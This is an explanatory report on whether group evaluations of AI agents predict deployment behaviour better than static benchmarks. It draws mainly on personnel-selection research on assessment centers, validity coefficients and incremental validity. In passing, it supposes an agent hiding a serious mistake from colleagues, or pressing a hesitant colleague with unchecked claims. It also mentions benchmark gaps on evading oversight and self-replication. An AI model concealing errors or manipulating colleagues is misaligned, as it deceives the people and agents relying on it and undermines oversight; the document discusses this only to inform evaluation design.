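# Do group evaluations of AI agents predict deployment behaviour better than static benchmarks?

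## What it means for a test to predict behaviour

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers mostly test them one at a time on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But at work, agents increasingly share a job with other agents and with people, and researchers have started to build tests in which several parties interact. Employers faced much the same problem with job candidates decades ago. In 1956, AT&T ran the first industrial assessment center, a selection procedure in which trained observers rate candidates across several job simulations. By 1987, an estimated 2,000 organisations used the method. That year, *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity*, by Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, pooled 50 studies that compared assessment center scores with some measure of success at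 work.

Suppose a developer is choosing one of six models to join a purchasing team. The team already has two agents, which find suppliers and check contracts, and a human manager who approves the orders. Benchmark scores for all six models are public. The developer could also run a group evaluation, a test in which an AI agent interacts with at least two other parties, human or AI, whose behaviour depends on what the agent does. This would require writing scenarios, supplying the other parties, running every model many times and finding someone to judge the transcripts. Whether the evaluation is worth the expense depends on how much it would improve the forecast of the chosen model's behaviour, and personnel psychologists have a method for measuring that improvement.

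### Predictors, criteria and kinds of validity

A predictor is a test score that someone uses to forecast later behaviour, and the criterion is that behaviour as measured. In personnel selection, criteria are measures of job performance "such as performance appraisals or peer reviews", according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003). The criteria in the studies that Gaugler and colleagues pooled included supervisors' ratings of performance or potential, training results, salary, promotions and staff turnover. These are only indirect measures of good management, since a promotion, for example, also depends on whether a post falls vacant. The developer in the example has the same difficulty, because "works well in the team" becomes a criterion only once someone decides what to count (such as orders the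 manager sends back or errors the agent reports unprompted) and over how many weeks.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between predictor and criterion, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variance in the criterion that the predictor accounts for, so a predictor with a validity of .50 accounts for a quarter of the variance. In the 1987 analysis, the corrected average validity for human assessment centers was .37.

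A correlation measures how well a test predicts the order of agents' scores more than how well it predicts the scores themselves. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) predicted agents' full benchmark scores from a subset of the tasks. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predictions put the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation above .90, but missed the actual scores so badly that guessing the average would have done better. Order may be enough for picking the best of six models, but not for deciding whether any of them makes few enough mistakes to handle money.

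Predicting behaviour is only one sense in which a test can be valid. A test has content validity if its tasks are a fair sample of the job, and construct validity if it measures the trait it is named for, such as leadership or common sense. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies these distinctions to AI agents and uses real-world deployment performance as the criterion for predictive validity. As an example of poor content validity, it cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 public benchmark questions by the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities and found none on evading human oversight or self-replication.

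In practice, a test can have one of these kinds of validity and lack another. Assessment centers predict occupational success well, according to *Assessment Centers*, a guide from the US Office of Personnel Management, but there is little evidence that they reveal a person's relative strengths and weaknesses. Observers rate people on traits or skills, such as planning or influence, in several exercises. The ratings tend to depend more on the exercise than on the trait or skill being rated, though the total score can still predict who will do well.

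Conversely, a test can look more like a proper measure without predicting any better. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open-weight models four well-known tests of common sense and four repaired versions, two that leave out bad items and two that reword the questions. The repairs did not reliably improve predictions of performance on eight other language tasks, and one repaired version predicted much worse on one task. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, correlated .88 with performance on a task about other people's false beliefs, while scores on its paraphrased version correlated only .35. The eight tasks were themselves short tests, some with fewer than a hundred items, so the study shows how well one test predicts another and is only indirect evidence about predicting performance at work.

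Stability is a weaker standard than any of these, though papers on AI agents sometimes call it "validity". *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which ranks models on how well they work with others, includes good checks in its section on the validity of its score. Held-out tasks rank the 24 entries almost as the public tasks do, and scores from repeated runs correlate at .98 or higher. These checks show that the test gives consistent results, but not whether those results predict anything outside the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) comes closer by proposing to judge agent leaderboards by "predictive validity", which it defines as the correlation between models' ranks on the tasks in the sample and their ranks on tasks outside it. This is narrower than the term's meaning in personnel testing, where the criterion must be behaviour on the job.

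### What a second test adds

The developer already has benchmark scores, so a group evaluation should improve on the predictions those scores give, not just be valid on its own. The improvement in prediction from adding a new test to those already in use is called incremental validity. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the idea to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that predicting better than chance was too low a standard. He held that a test meant for practical use should improve on what a brief interview and simple biographical facts already provide, and preferably on cheaper tests too.

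Three correlations determine the gain. Let r₁ be the validity of the benchmark, r₂ the validity of the group evaluation, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two tests. If a regression gives each test the weight that fits best, the share of variance in the criterion that they explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose a benchmark has a validity of .50 and a group exercise has a validity of .40. The benchmark alone explains .25 of the variance. If the two tests correlate .60, the numerator is .25 + .16 − .24 = .17, the denominator is .64, and R² is about .266, so the group exercise adds about .016. If they correlate only .10, the numerator is .37, the denominator is .99, and R² is about .374, so the exercise, with the same validity, adds about .124, nearly eight times as much.

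Rearranging the formula shows why a valid test can add very little to a benchmark it overlaps with. The added share equals (r₂ − r₁·r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²), where r₁·r₁₂ is the validity the group exercise would have if it predicted behaviour only through its overlap with the benchmark. If the two tests correlate at .60, that product is .30, so overlap accounts for all but .10 of the exercise's validity of .40. If they correlate at .10, the product is only .05, which leaves .35 that overlap doesn't account for.

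Tests of AI models overlap a great deal, if existing benchmarks are a guide. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including four built to stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. If the correlation in the example is set to .79, the group exercise adds less than one ten-thousandth.

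| Correlation between the two tests | Added R², best-fitting weights | Change in R², equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | +.124 | +.118 |
| .60 | +.016 | +.003 |
| .79 | +.000 | −.024 |

*Benchmark validity .50, group-exercise validity .40.*

The right-hand column matters because people choosing between models usually average the scores instead of running a regression. In the example, equal weights cancel most of the gain from a second test at an overlap of .60, and at .79 the average predicts worse than the benchmark alone. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* re-examined the published evidence on hiring tests to find the conditions under which equal weights cancel the gain. It also considers selection in stages, where only those who pass the first test take the second, which can change whether a second test is worth adding. A developer who shortlists models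 by benchmark and runs the group evaluation on the finalists is selecting in stages.

The overlap is also the only part of the calculation that a developer can estimate from test scores alone, without deployment data. *The Relationship between the Validity of a Single Test and its Contribution* (Horst, 1951) proves that, before any criterion data arrive, one can calculate how valid an experimental test must be to improve a battery of tests. For a single benchmark with a validity of .50 and an overlap of .79, a group exercise needs a validity above roughly .40 to receive any positive weight. If a pilot run shows an overlap of .30 instead, the threshold falls to .15.

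Sechrest's demand for comparison with easy information also applies to AI, where the equivalent of a few biographical facts is a model's release date. In Zhu's data, release timing and model scale alone explained about 46% of the variance in scores on a work-like benchmark left out of the calculation. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%. Splitting those eleven into three underlying factors raised the figure to 81%, even though the usual statistical rule supported keeping only one factor. The three factors therefore captured a little more than general capability, but the gain reversed under a different family of statistical models. Zhu also notes that every quantity in the study comes from one leaderboard, and that testing whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks would require an external criterion.

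Gevers and Daelemans found the same problem with common-sense tests. Several raw correlations with the further tasks were high, but none remained statistically significant after they controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. With 23 models, the analysis had little power and could have missed a real improvement in prediction.

A test that improves on existing predictions may still not be worth using. Hunsley and Meyer recall two old warnings: the improvement can be too small to justify the cost of the test, and when the event being predicted is very rare, any valid test is likely to add extremely little. The second warning is relevant to agents because the behaviour that worries a developer most, such as an agent hiding a serious mistake from its colleagues, may occur only once in many thousands of tasks.

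### From group exercises to group evaluations

The best-known group exercise in hiring is the leaderless group discussion, in which candidates solve a problem together without an appointed leader. The Personnel Psychology Centre's *Best Practices for Using Group Assessments for Selection*, written for Canadian government departments, describes one that Environment and Climate Change Canada used for senior managers. Four to six candidates received a fictional but realistic environmental problem. Each candidate presented a plan, and then the group worked towards a solution. Three Directors General assessed four leadership competencies, each taking notes on one or two assigned candidates. The assessors reported that the exercise played a significant part in choosing very competent managers. This is their impression, and it does not show whether ratings in the exercise correlated with what those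 managers did afterwards.

In 2000, the International Task Force on Assessment Center Guidelines reserved the name "assessment center" for a longer procedure than one such discussion. It did so in *Guidelines and Ethical Considerations for Assessment Center Operations*, and the later edition (Rupp, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) keeps the restriction. Under the 2000 rules, designers first analyse the job, or its projected tasks if it does not exist yet, to decide which behaviours matter. They then choose several techniques, at least one of them a job simulation. In a typical simulation, the in-basket exercise, the candidate plays someone new to the post and works through a pile of memos and messages. Several trained assessors record what each candidate does, write up each exercise separately, and only then pool their judgements, in a meeting or by a statistical formula. A computer program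 may do the assessing if it evaluates behaviour at least as well as a human assessor. The method requires candidates to show the behaviour, so neither multiple-choice tests nor interviews about what they would do qualify on their own.

Many AI benchmarks would fail that last requirement. A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a model answers with no other party reacting to it. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's answer to one question does not change the next. In a single-agent interactive test, the surroundings respond to what the agent does. In τ²-Bench, one of the work-like benchmarks in Zhu's set, the agent handles a service request from a simulated customer, and what the customer does next depends on what the agent said. Such a test is not a group evaluation, because there is only one other party.

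Group tests allow behaviour that two-party tests cannot. With two parties, every message has one possible reader, and any work the agent leaves undone falls to the other side. With three or more, two can outvote one, an agent can leave work to whichever colleague picks it up, and a false claim can come back from someone who merely repeated it. If conversations with a simulated customer predicted deployment behaviour better than science questions did, that would be evidence for interactive testing, but it would not show whether testing in groups improves prediction further. Interactive tests also don't necessarily provide information that static ones miss. In Zhu's data, the four work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, although τ²-Bench correlated somewhat less with the rest.

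### Conduct, contribution and outcome

A group evaluation can try to predict three different things, and a score that predicts one may not predict the others. The narrowest is the conduct of the focal agent (the one the developer is evaluating), such as whether it shares what it knows, stays within its authority and admits errors. Assessors rate this kind of conduct in leaderless group discussions. The second is the agent's contribution to the team, meaning how much better or worse the team does with this agent than with another in its place. The third is the outcome of the whole system, such as whether the purchasing team orders the right parts at a fair price.

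An agent in the purchasing team might behave impeccably and contribute nothing, because the contract-checking agent repeats all its work. It might contribute a great deal by using unchecked claims to push a hesitant colleague into decisions. The team might also succeed because the human manager catches every mistake. If the developer's criterion is the number of bad orders that reach a supplier, that number depends as much on the manager's diligence as on any model's behaviour, and even an excellent measure of the focal agent's conduct will correlate with it only weakly. Developers therefore have to decide which outcome they want to predict before they choose a test.

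### Where the comparison with job candidates is weakest

Unlike the people an employer hires, copies of a model are nearly identical, differing only through randomness in their outputs and whatever each one happens to read. A developer can therefore test one model in hundreds of groups at the same time and learn its average conduct far more precisely than any assessor could learn a person's. But calculating a validity coefficient requires differences between candidates, and hundreds of runs of one model still count as one candidate. A wrong forecast also does more harm, because every copy shares the fault.

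It is also unclear what counts as the candidate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* points out that an agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability that cuts agents off after a limited amount of text. The limit makes the score invalid as a measure of what the model can do in general. The score is a sound measure of the model with that scaffold and limit, but it may not apply to a customer who allows more text. How candidates are counted can also change a result. Zhu had decided in advance that release date would count as a major influence if removing it shrank the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. When each setting of a model counted as a separate candidate, the drop was 14.9 points and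 the hypothesis failed. With one entry per model, the drop was 24.1 points and the hypothesis passed.

People change too, but slowly. Some of the studies that Gaugler and colleagues collected counted promotions up to ten years after the assessment, and the people promoted were still recognisably the same as when they were assessed. An agent's operator can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, give it a new tool, or move it to the vendor's next version, and the validity coefficient then describes a system no longer in use. The developer has to assume that a relation found among older models holds for a new one, but this assumption can be tested. Gevers and Daelemans fitted their forecasts on five model families and tested them on a sixth, holding out each family in turn. Common-sense scores clearly and consistently improved the predictions for two of the eight tasks.

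## How well group exercises predict people's job performance

Since the 1950s, employers and psychologists have compared assessment center scores with people's later success at work. Most of their studies report one correlation for the center's overall rating, which combines a group discussion with other exercises and often with written tests. In the analysis by Gaugler and colleagues, 106 coefficients had information on whether the center gave an intelligence test, and 78 of those came from centers that did. The validity of an overall rating is therefore a poor guide to the validity of a group exercise alone, which is much lower.

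### Whole assessment centers

Gaugler and colleagues' average validity of .37 is a corrected figure. The raw average was .29, from 107 coefficients and 12,235 people, and individual coefficients ranged from −.25 to .78. Chance explains much of that spread, since most studies followed only 40 to 50 candidates. But chance and the other statistical distortions the researchers could estimate accounted for only 54% of the variation, so some centers probably predict better than others. Validity was higher in centers that used more types of exercise, had psychologists instead of managers as assessors, or asked candidates to rate one another, but extra days of assessor training made no difference.

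Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson (2007), in *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, pooled 26 later studies from 1985 to 2005. They measured job performance only by supervisors' ratings, and found clearly lower validity than the older studies had. They suggest this was because employers had started to screen candidates more heavily before sending them to an expensive assessment center, which would leave the candidates more alike.

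| Meta-analysis | Criterion | Studies | Raw validity | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaugler and colleagues | All criteria | 47 | .29 | .37 |
| | Ratings of job performance | 29 | .25 | .36 |
| | Ratings of potential | 9 | .40 | .53 |
| | Career progress | 22 | .30 | .36 |
| Hermelin and colleagues | Supervisors' performance ratings | 26 | .17 | .28 |

*The predictor in every row is the overall rating from the center.*

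Arthur and colleagues (2003) instead examined ratings on separate dimensions, such as planning or influence. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* (Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) reports that individual dimensions in that study had validities from .25 to .39, and that a weighted combination of four reached .45. Meriac and colleagues' own combination of seven dimensions reached .40. Both combinations used the weights that best fit the data. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* disputes that such ratings measure the traits they name, but the ratings could predict job performance either way.

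### From raw to corrected validity

Two corrections produce the larger figures in the table. The first deals with range restriction. An employer can compare scores with job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired the high scorers, their scores lie closer together than the applicants' scores did, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Let r be the raw correlation, and let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people in the study. The usual correction is

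corrected r = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If r is .25 and the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 80% of that among applicants, U is 1.25 and the corrected validity is about .31.

The second correction deals with an unreliable criterion. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and no test can predict the random part of a rating. The correction divides the validity by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which is the correlation to expect between two equally good measurements of the same performance:

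corrected r = r / √(criterion reliability)

Correcting a raw validity of .25 for a reliability of .60 gives about .32. For job performance ratings, Gaugler and colleagues corrected for both unreliability and range restriction. Their average factor for range restriction was .902 and their average square root of reliability was .774, which raised the validity from .25 to .25 / (.902 × .774), or .36.

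Researchers disagree about which reliability figure to use. Hermelin and colleagues used .52, the average from two large meta-analyses of supervisors' ratings. Meriac and colleagues used .90, which measures how well the items on one supervisor's rating form agree with each other. They argue that .52 is too low, because employees whose performance varies little are hard to tell apart, and that using it exaggerates validity. Hermelin and colleagues' validity figure after the first correction was .20. Using a reliability of .52 raises it to .28, while using .90 raises it only to .21.

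Agreement between items is a weak standard for predicting what an employee does. A supervisor who likes someone may mark every item high, so the items will agree even if another supervisor would have marked them all low. Agreement between supervisors is closer to what an employer needs, but the right reliability value to assume varies with the job. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from the professional society for industrial psychologists, advises employers to look for local evidence of reliability instead of assuming .52 everywhere.

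The dispute over range restriction has changed the published figures even more. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain an error they had identified the year before. For decades, meta-analysts had estimated range restriction from predictive studies, in which applicants take a test and researchers measure their performance later, and had applied the same correction to every study. Restriction can be severe in predictive studies, but about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning that current employees took the test. Restriction in those is usually small because the employer had not used the new test to hire anyone.

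Oh, Le and Roth objected that restriction can also be substantial in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only under unusual conditions, such as when the new test correlates above .70 with whatever the employer used for hiring and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They therefore make no correction when they lack a sound estimate of the restriction. Some validities may be too low as a result, which they consider better than a large overcorrection.

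### The group discussion on its own

Hoffman, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of the Content, Criterion-Related, and Construct-Related Validity of Assessment Center*, estimated validity separately for five types of exercise: leaderless group discussions, in-baskets, role-plays, case analyses and presentations. The estimates for all five were between .16 and .19. A group discussion on its own therefore accounts for roughly 3% of the variance in job performance, and its validity is about half the .37 often quoted for assessment centers.

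Combining exercises explains much of the difference. If k exercises each have validity v and correlate with one another at an average of c, the validity of their average is

v·√k / √(1 + (k − 1)·c)

Five exercises that each have a validity of .17 and correlate with one another at .30, a value chosen for illustration, have a combined validity of about .26. This is close to what Hermelin and colleagues found for whole assessment centers, and a center can reach it without any especially good exercise. The calculation also fits the finding that centers with more types of exercise predict performance better.

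These figures don't show that working in a group makes an exercise more predictive, since the in-basket, which candidates do alone, falls within the same narrow range. Hoffman and colleagues also analysed descriptions of the exercises and found some evidence of complexity, ambiguity and contact between people, but not necessarily of interdependence. Candidates may talk to one another without needing each other in order to succeed, and a discussion like that tests teamwork less well than its format suggests.

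Assessors can predict job performance without a group exercise. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2014) pooled 39 studies of procedures in which an assessor combined several methods to judge one candidate at a time. The assessors' recommendations were useful predictors, and more so when the same assessor judged every candidate. But validity varied widely between studies, and there was considerable evidence that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Some of an assessment center's success may likewise come from using several methods and experienced judges, neither of which requires candidates to meet.

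*Incremental Validity of Leaderless Group Discussion Ratings* (Borteyrou, Lievens and colleagues, 2015) followed, over ten years, 93 French naval officers at an academy for high-level executive posts. Adding group discussion ratings to ability and personality tests improved predictions of how fast and how often the officers were promoted. Employers need this kind of comparison with cheaper tests, but the sample is small. If the true validity of a group discussion is about .17, a study of 93 people will detect it less than 40% of the time, and the studies that do detect it will tend to overstate it. A commanding manner in meetings may also count for more in naval promotions than in many other jobs.

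### Questionnaires and ability tests

Personality questionnaires usually ask people whether they agree with short statements about themselves. Psychologists group the answers into five broad traits. Of these, conscientiousness, roughly how organised and dependable someone is, best predicts job performance. The table shows Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates beside the revised ones from Sackett and colleagues.

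| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .23 |
| Assessment center | .37 | .29 | .33 |
| Situational judgment test (knowledge) | | .26 | |
| Conscientiousness, questions about work | | .25 | |
| Conscientiousness, general questions | .31 | .21 | |
| Extraversion, general questions | | .11 | |
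| Emotional stability, general questions | | .09 | |

The two estimates changed for different reasons. The lower figure for ability comes from 113 studies conducted in the 21st century, while the 1998 estimate used only data that is now at least 50 years old. One proposed explanation is that ability explains less of job performance now that manufacturing jobs are less important and teamwork is more so. The higher figure for assessment centers comes only from a change in the assumed reliability of supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues had used .60, but newer evidence put the value at .46 for managers, who are the usual candidates at these centers.

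Personality questions about how people behave at work predict job performance better than questions about how they behave in general. The validity rises from .11 to .21 for extraversion and from .09 to .23 for emotional stability. A questionnaire that asks about work can therefore match or exceed the .16 to .19 for a group discussion, and it costs far less. These figures come from different studies of different people, so they don't settle which test an employer should prefer.

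### Comparing tests on the same people

Studies of assessment centers mostly follow managers, while the old data on ability tests came mainly from manufacturing jobs. If supervisors judge managers on how they handle people and factory workers on how much they produce, a difference in validity may reflect the jobs more than the tests. Researchers may also have corrected the results differently in the two sets of studies. Giving the same people both an assessment center and an ability test, and judging their job performance by the same criterion, removes these differences between the studies.

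*Assessment Centers Versus Cognitive Ability Tests* (Sackett, Shewach and Keiser, 2017) compares the two methods using 17 samples. After comparable corrections, the average validity was .44 for assessment centers and .22 for ability tests. This reverses the order of the 1998 estimates, which were .51 for ability tests and .37 for assessment centers.

Sackett, Shewach and Keiser suggest that the reversal arose because employers had often screened the candidates on ability before the assessment center, and because studies of centers tend to use criteria that depend less on ability. Ability may therefore matter a great deal for getting into the pool of candidates but much less for distinguishing between them. Hermelin and colleagues found signs of the same effect. In six of their studies, candidates took an ability test at the same stage as the assessment center, and the test's average raw validity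 was only .10. Earlier meta-analyses had found raw values between .22 and .29 for ability tests on their own.

The .22 is still the relevant figure for an employer who already screens on ability, because it describes the candidates who remain. The same applies to a developer who shortlists AI models by benchmark. The finalists' benchmark scores will be close together, so they may be little help in predicting which finalist will behave best, even if benchmarks predict well across all models.

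The 17 samples compare whole assessment centers with ability tests, so they do not show that a group discussion would predict job performance better than a personality questionnaire. Their correlation of .44 is also well above the average for assessment centers.

### What a center adds to cheaper tests

Collins and colleagues (2003) asked whether ability and personality tests could replace assessment centers. They found that the tests together had a multiple correlation of .84 with centers' overall ratings, so the tests could account for about 70% of the variance in the ratings. They suggested that employers might be able to use written tests instead of the more expensive centers. But they had no data on job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the remaining 30% was noise or information that would help predict it.

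Meriac and colleagues combined correlations from 48 samples to predict supervisors' ratings of job performance, adding the predictors in steps. Ability alone explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding five personality traits raised this to 20%, and adding seven dimensions from assessment centers raised it to 30%. With uncorrected correlations, the dimensions added 6 percentage points instead of 10. Planning and organising accounted for more than half of the gain. Influencing others, which a group discussion seems well suited to show, added about 1 point once planning, problem solving and drive were included.

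Meriac and colleagues also found much less overlap than Collins and colleagues had. Ability and personality together explained no more than 12% of the variance in any one dimension. Collins and colleagues used overall ratings, which can draw on test results that assessors have seen, while Meriac and colleagues used dimension ratings, which may stay closer to what candidates did. But only one of the studies that Meriac and colleagues collected stated clearly whether assessors knew the test scores. If many did, the measured overlap is too high and the true gain from assessment centers is larger than 10 points.

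Their calculation also has a weakness, because each correlation comes from a different set of studies. The correlation between ability and performance is based on 38,350 people, but those between personality and performance are based on only 60 to 174. Their estimate for extraversion, .26, is more than twice the .11 in Sackett and colleagues' table. The gain beyond ability is therefore better supported than the gain beyond personality.

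Estimates of the gain also depend heavily on which validities are used in the formula for two tests. The next table shows the results for four published pairs of validities for ability tests and assessment centers. All four assume a correlation of .43 between the two tests, a figure from Scholz and Schuler's 1993 meta-analysis that Meriac and colleagues cite.

| Source of the validities | Ability | Center | R² from ability alone | Added by center |
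|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | .51 | .37 | .260 | +.028 |
| Reanalysis of 2022 | .31 | .29 | .096 | +.030 |
| Reanalysis with later updates | .23 | .33 | .053 | +.066 |
| Same people, 2017 | .22 | .44 | .048 | +.146 |

The estimated gain in the last row is five times the gain in the first, so an employer could reasonably conclude from the oldest estimates that an assessment center was a waste of money, or from the same-sample estimates that it was worth the money. None of the rows describes a group discussion, which has a validity of about .17. If that figure replaced the center's validity in the third row and the overlap stayed the same, the discussion would add less than .01.

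The gain also depends on what the employer wants to predict. *Incremental Validity of Assessment Centre Exercise Ratings* (Hesqua, 2018) studied 425 financial intermediaries in South Africa who had completed a role-play and an in-basket exercise. The exercises explained 7% of the variance in professional examination marks beyond what ability explained. They added nothing significant to the prediction of sales, while a personality questionnaire added 8%. The analysis used only predictors that had already correlated with the outcome, which tends to make them look stronger, so the contrast between the two outcomes is more informative than the exact percentages.

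### When scores influence the criterion

A validity coefficient can be too high because the test influences the behaviour or judgement it is meant to predict. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. A supervisor who has read an employee's assessment centre report may give higher ratings because of it. The problem is worse when the outcome is promotion. If a company promotes people who did well at its assessment centre, their scores will predict promotion whether or not they are better managers.

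Gaugler and colleagues checked whether knowledge of the scores had inflated the validity of assessment centers. They judged such contamination at least plausible for 30 of 105 validity coefficients, and serious enough to explain most of the result for five. Yet coefficients with a higher risk of contamination were no larger than the others. The corrected validity was .36 in experiments where the employer did not use the scores, compared with .39 in predictive studies where candidates received feedback. Knowledge of the scores therefore cannot explain most of the centers' validity. The one exception was that scores predicted ratings of potential better when candidates had received feedback.

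A subtler form of this problem is harder to rule out. Assessors are often managers, and may share supervisors' idea of what a good manager looks like. A confident, talkative candidate could then impress the assessors and later the supervisor without doing better work. Gaugler and colleagues leave this possibility open. The higher validity for ratings of potential is consistent with it, since those ratings record what supervisors expect of someone rather than what that person has achieved. But psychologists predicted better than managers did, which is evidence against it, because managers should know the company's ideal best.

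Group discussions may be especially prone to this problem. Hoffman and colleagues found that performance in center exercises was modestly related to extraversion but largely unrelated to agreeableness and conscientiousness, the traits one might expect to matter most for helping colleagues and finishing shared work. Supervisors' ratings may not show whether the exercises capture such behaviour either. In 2007, Hermelin and colleagues knew of no study that had linked center ratings to citizenship performance, which is what people do for colleagues and the organisation beyond their own tasks. They found this surprising because one of the main reasons to use a center is to measure how people deal with others.

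### Cost

Assessment centers are among the most expensive methods in personnel selection. Meriac and colleagues think the gain in prediction justifies the cost. They add that candidates like centers and that centers produce smaller score differences between demographic groups than other tests do. But they compare only validities, without comparing costs, and their argument concerns complete centers. An employer who ran only the group discussion would save most of the expense but lose the benefit of combining several exercises.

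Cheaper tests can capture some of the same behaviour. A situational judgment test describes a problem at work, such as a dispute between two colleagues, and asks the candidate to choose among possible responses. It has a validity of .26, higher than a group discussion, and many people can take it at once. Hermelin and colleagues therefore called for research on what assessment centers add to such tests, which is a harder comparison than the usual one with ability tests.

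Employers can also combine other methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of six used together: an ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a structured interview, biographical data, an integrity test and a situational judgment test. The combination had a validity of .61, or .56 without the ability test. Borteyrou and colleagues held group discussions to a much easier standard, because their naval officers' ratings had to improve only on ability and personality tests.

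## Why scores follow the exercise more than the trait

Employers usually average a candidate's ratings on each dimension across the exercises. They may then tell the candidate that they plan well but have little influence over others. Employers who give such feedback assume that someone who plans well in one exercise also plans comparatively well in the next. Chris Dewberry's *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* traces doubts about this assumption to 1952, when Sakoda analysed the exercises that US intelligence had used in the Second World War to choose spies and saboteurs.

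### Three dimensions in three exercises

Suppose assessors rate planning, influence and judgement in a group discussion, an in-basket and a role-play. Each candidate receives nine ratings, which form 36 pairs. Psychologists lay out the 36 correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table, a format Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The dimensions are the traits, and the exercises are the methods of measuring them.

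If planning is a stable trait, candidates' planning scores in the discussion should correlate highly with their planning scores in the role-play. Planning and influence scores within the discussion should correlate less, since a good planner can be a poor persuader.

| Pair of ratings | Example | Pairs | Expected if dimensions are real | Average in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimension, different exercises | Planning in the discussion, planning in the role-play | 9 | High | .22 |
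| Different dimensions, same exercise | Planning and influence in the discussion | 9 | Lower | .61 |
| Different dimensions, different exercises | Planning in the discussion, influence in the role-play | 18 | Lowest | .20 |

The averages in the last column come from *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-, Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects* (2013). Putka and Hoffman studied 633 employees of a large US government organisation who went through three rounds of an assessment center for promotion to supervisor. Ratings of different dimensions within the same exercise correlated at .61. Ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated at .22, barely higher than the .20 for different dimensions in different exercises.

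Ratings of different dimensions in one exercise agree more than ratings of one dimension across exercises, a pattern psychologists call the exercise effect. Bowler and Woehr's 2006 meta-analysis found a pattern similar to the promotion center's, with averages of .25, .53 and .20 for the same three rows. Arthur, Woehr and Maldegen reported the opposite pattern in 2000, with .60 for the same dimension across exercises and .39 for different dimensions in one exercise. Putka and Hoffman suggest that a different rating procedure may explain that exception.

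### The size of the exercise effect

Sackett and Dreher reported the exercise effect in 1982. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could explain many correlations. If the ratings had measured dimensions such as planning, one factor should have linked the planning ratings from every exercise. Instead, the factors matched the exercises. Lance, Lambert and colleagues (2004) report in *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components* that dozens of later studies found the same.

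A 2001 review by Lievens and Conway seemed to contradict this by attributing 34% of the variance in ratings across 34 data sets to dimensions and another 34% to exercises. Lance and colleagues, who included Lievens and Conway, argued that an assumption in the statistical model had produced this result. The model treated a candidate's performances in different exercises as related only through the dimensions. But some people do better than others at nearly everything, and the exercise factors correlated at about .42. Because the model had no separate term for this correlation, it counted it as dimension variance.

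The reanalysis added five data sets and used one factor for each exercise, plus a general factor for whatever stayed the same about a candidate across exercises. In the twenty data sets that gave usable results, exercises accounted for an average of 52% of the variance and the general factor for 14%. When the researchers restored the old assumption, they got 36% and 27% from the same data.

The 14% describes the model's single general factor, so it doesn't estimate the effect of planning or any other separate dimension. A fuller model with separate dimensions gave usable results for only two data sets, and in those two, dimensions accounted for more variance than exercises did. A later simulation by Lance, Woehr and Meade found that the model with one general factor often appears to fit best even when the simulated data contain separate dimensions. The 2004 reanalysis is therefore good evidence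 that exercise effects are large, but weaker evidence that dimensions are absent.

### Rater error, real differences or poor design

Like supervisors, assessors may let one overall impression decide all their marks, an error known as halo. The exercise effect would then come from the ratings rather than the candidates' behaviour. In the promotion center, two assessors watched each exercise and rated the candidate before discussing what they had seen. They agreed well, with an average reliability of .76 for one assessor's rating, so errors particular to one assessor cannot explain most of the exercise effect. The two assessors could still share an error, for example if a confident opening impressed them both.

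*Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle* (Lievens, 2002) tested whether assessors can see real differences between dimensions. Actors played four candidates in a sales presentation and a group discussion, following scripts that fixed how well each candidate performed. The candidates differed in whether they did equally well in both exercises, and in whether they did better on some dimensions than others or about equally well on all of them. After two hours of training, 26 psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students rated videos of the performances.

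| Scripted candidate | Variance from dimensions | Variance from exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both exercises, uneven across dimensions | 31% | 3% |
| Same in both exercises, even across dimensions | 0% | 3% |
| Different in each exercise, even across dimensions | 7% | 30% |
| Different in each exercise, uneven across dimensions | 16% | 9% |

*Each row divides up the variance in ratings of one candidate. Disagreement between assessors, interactions and error make up the rest.*

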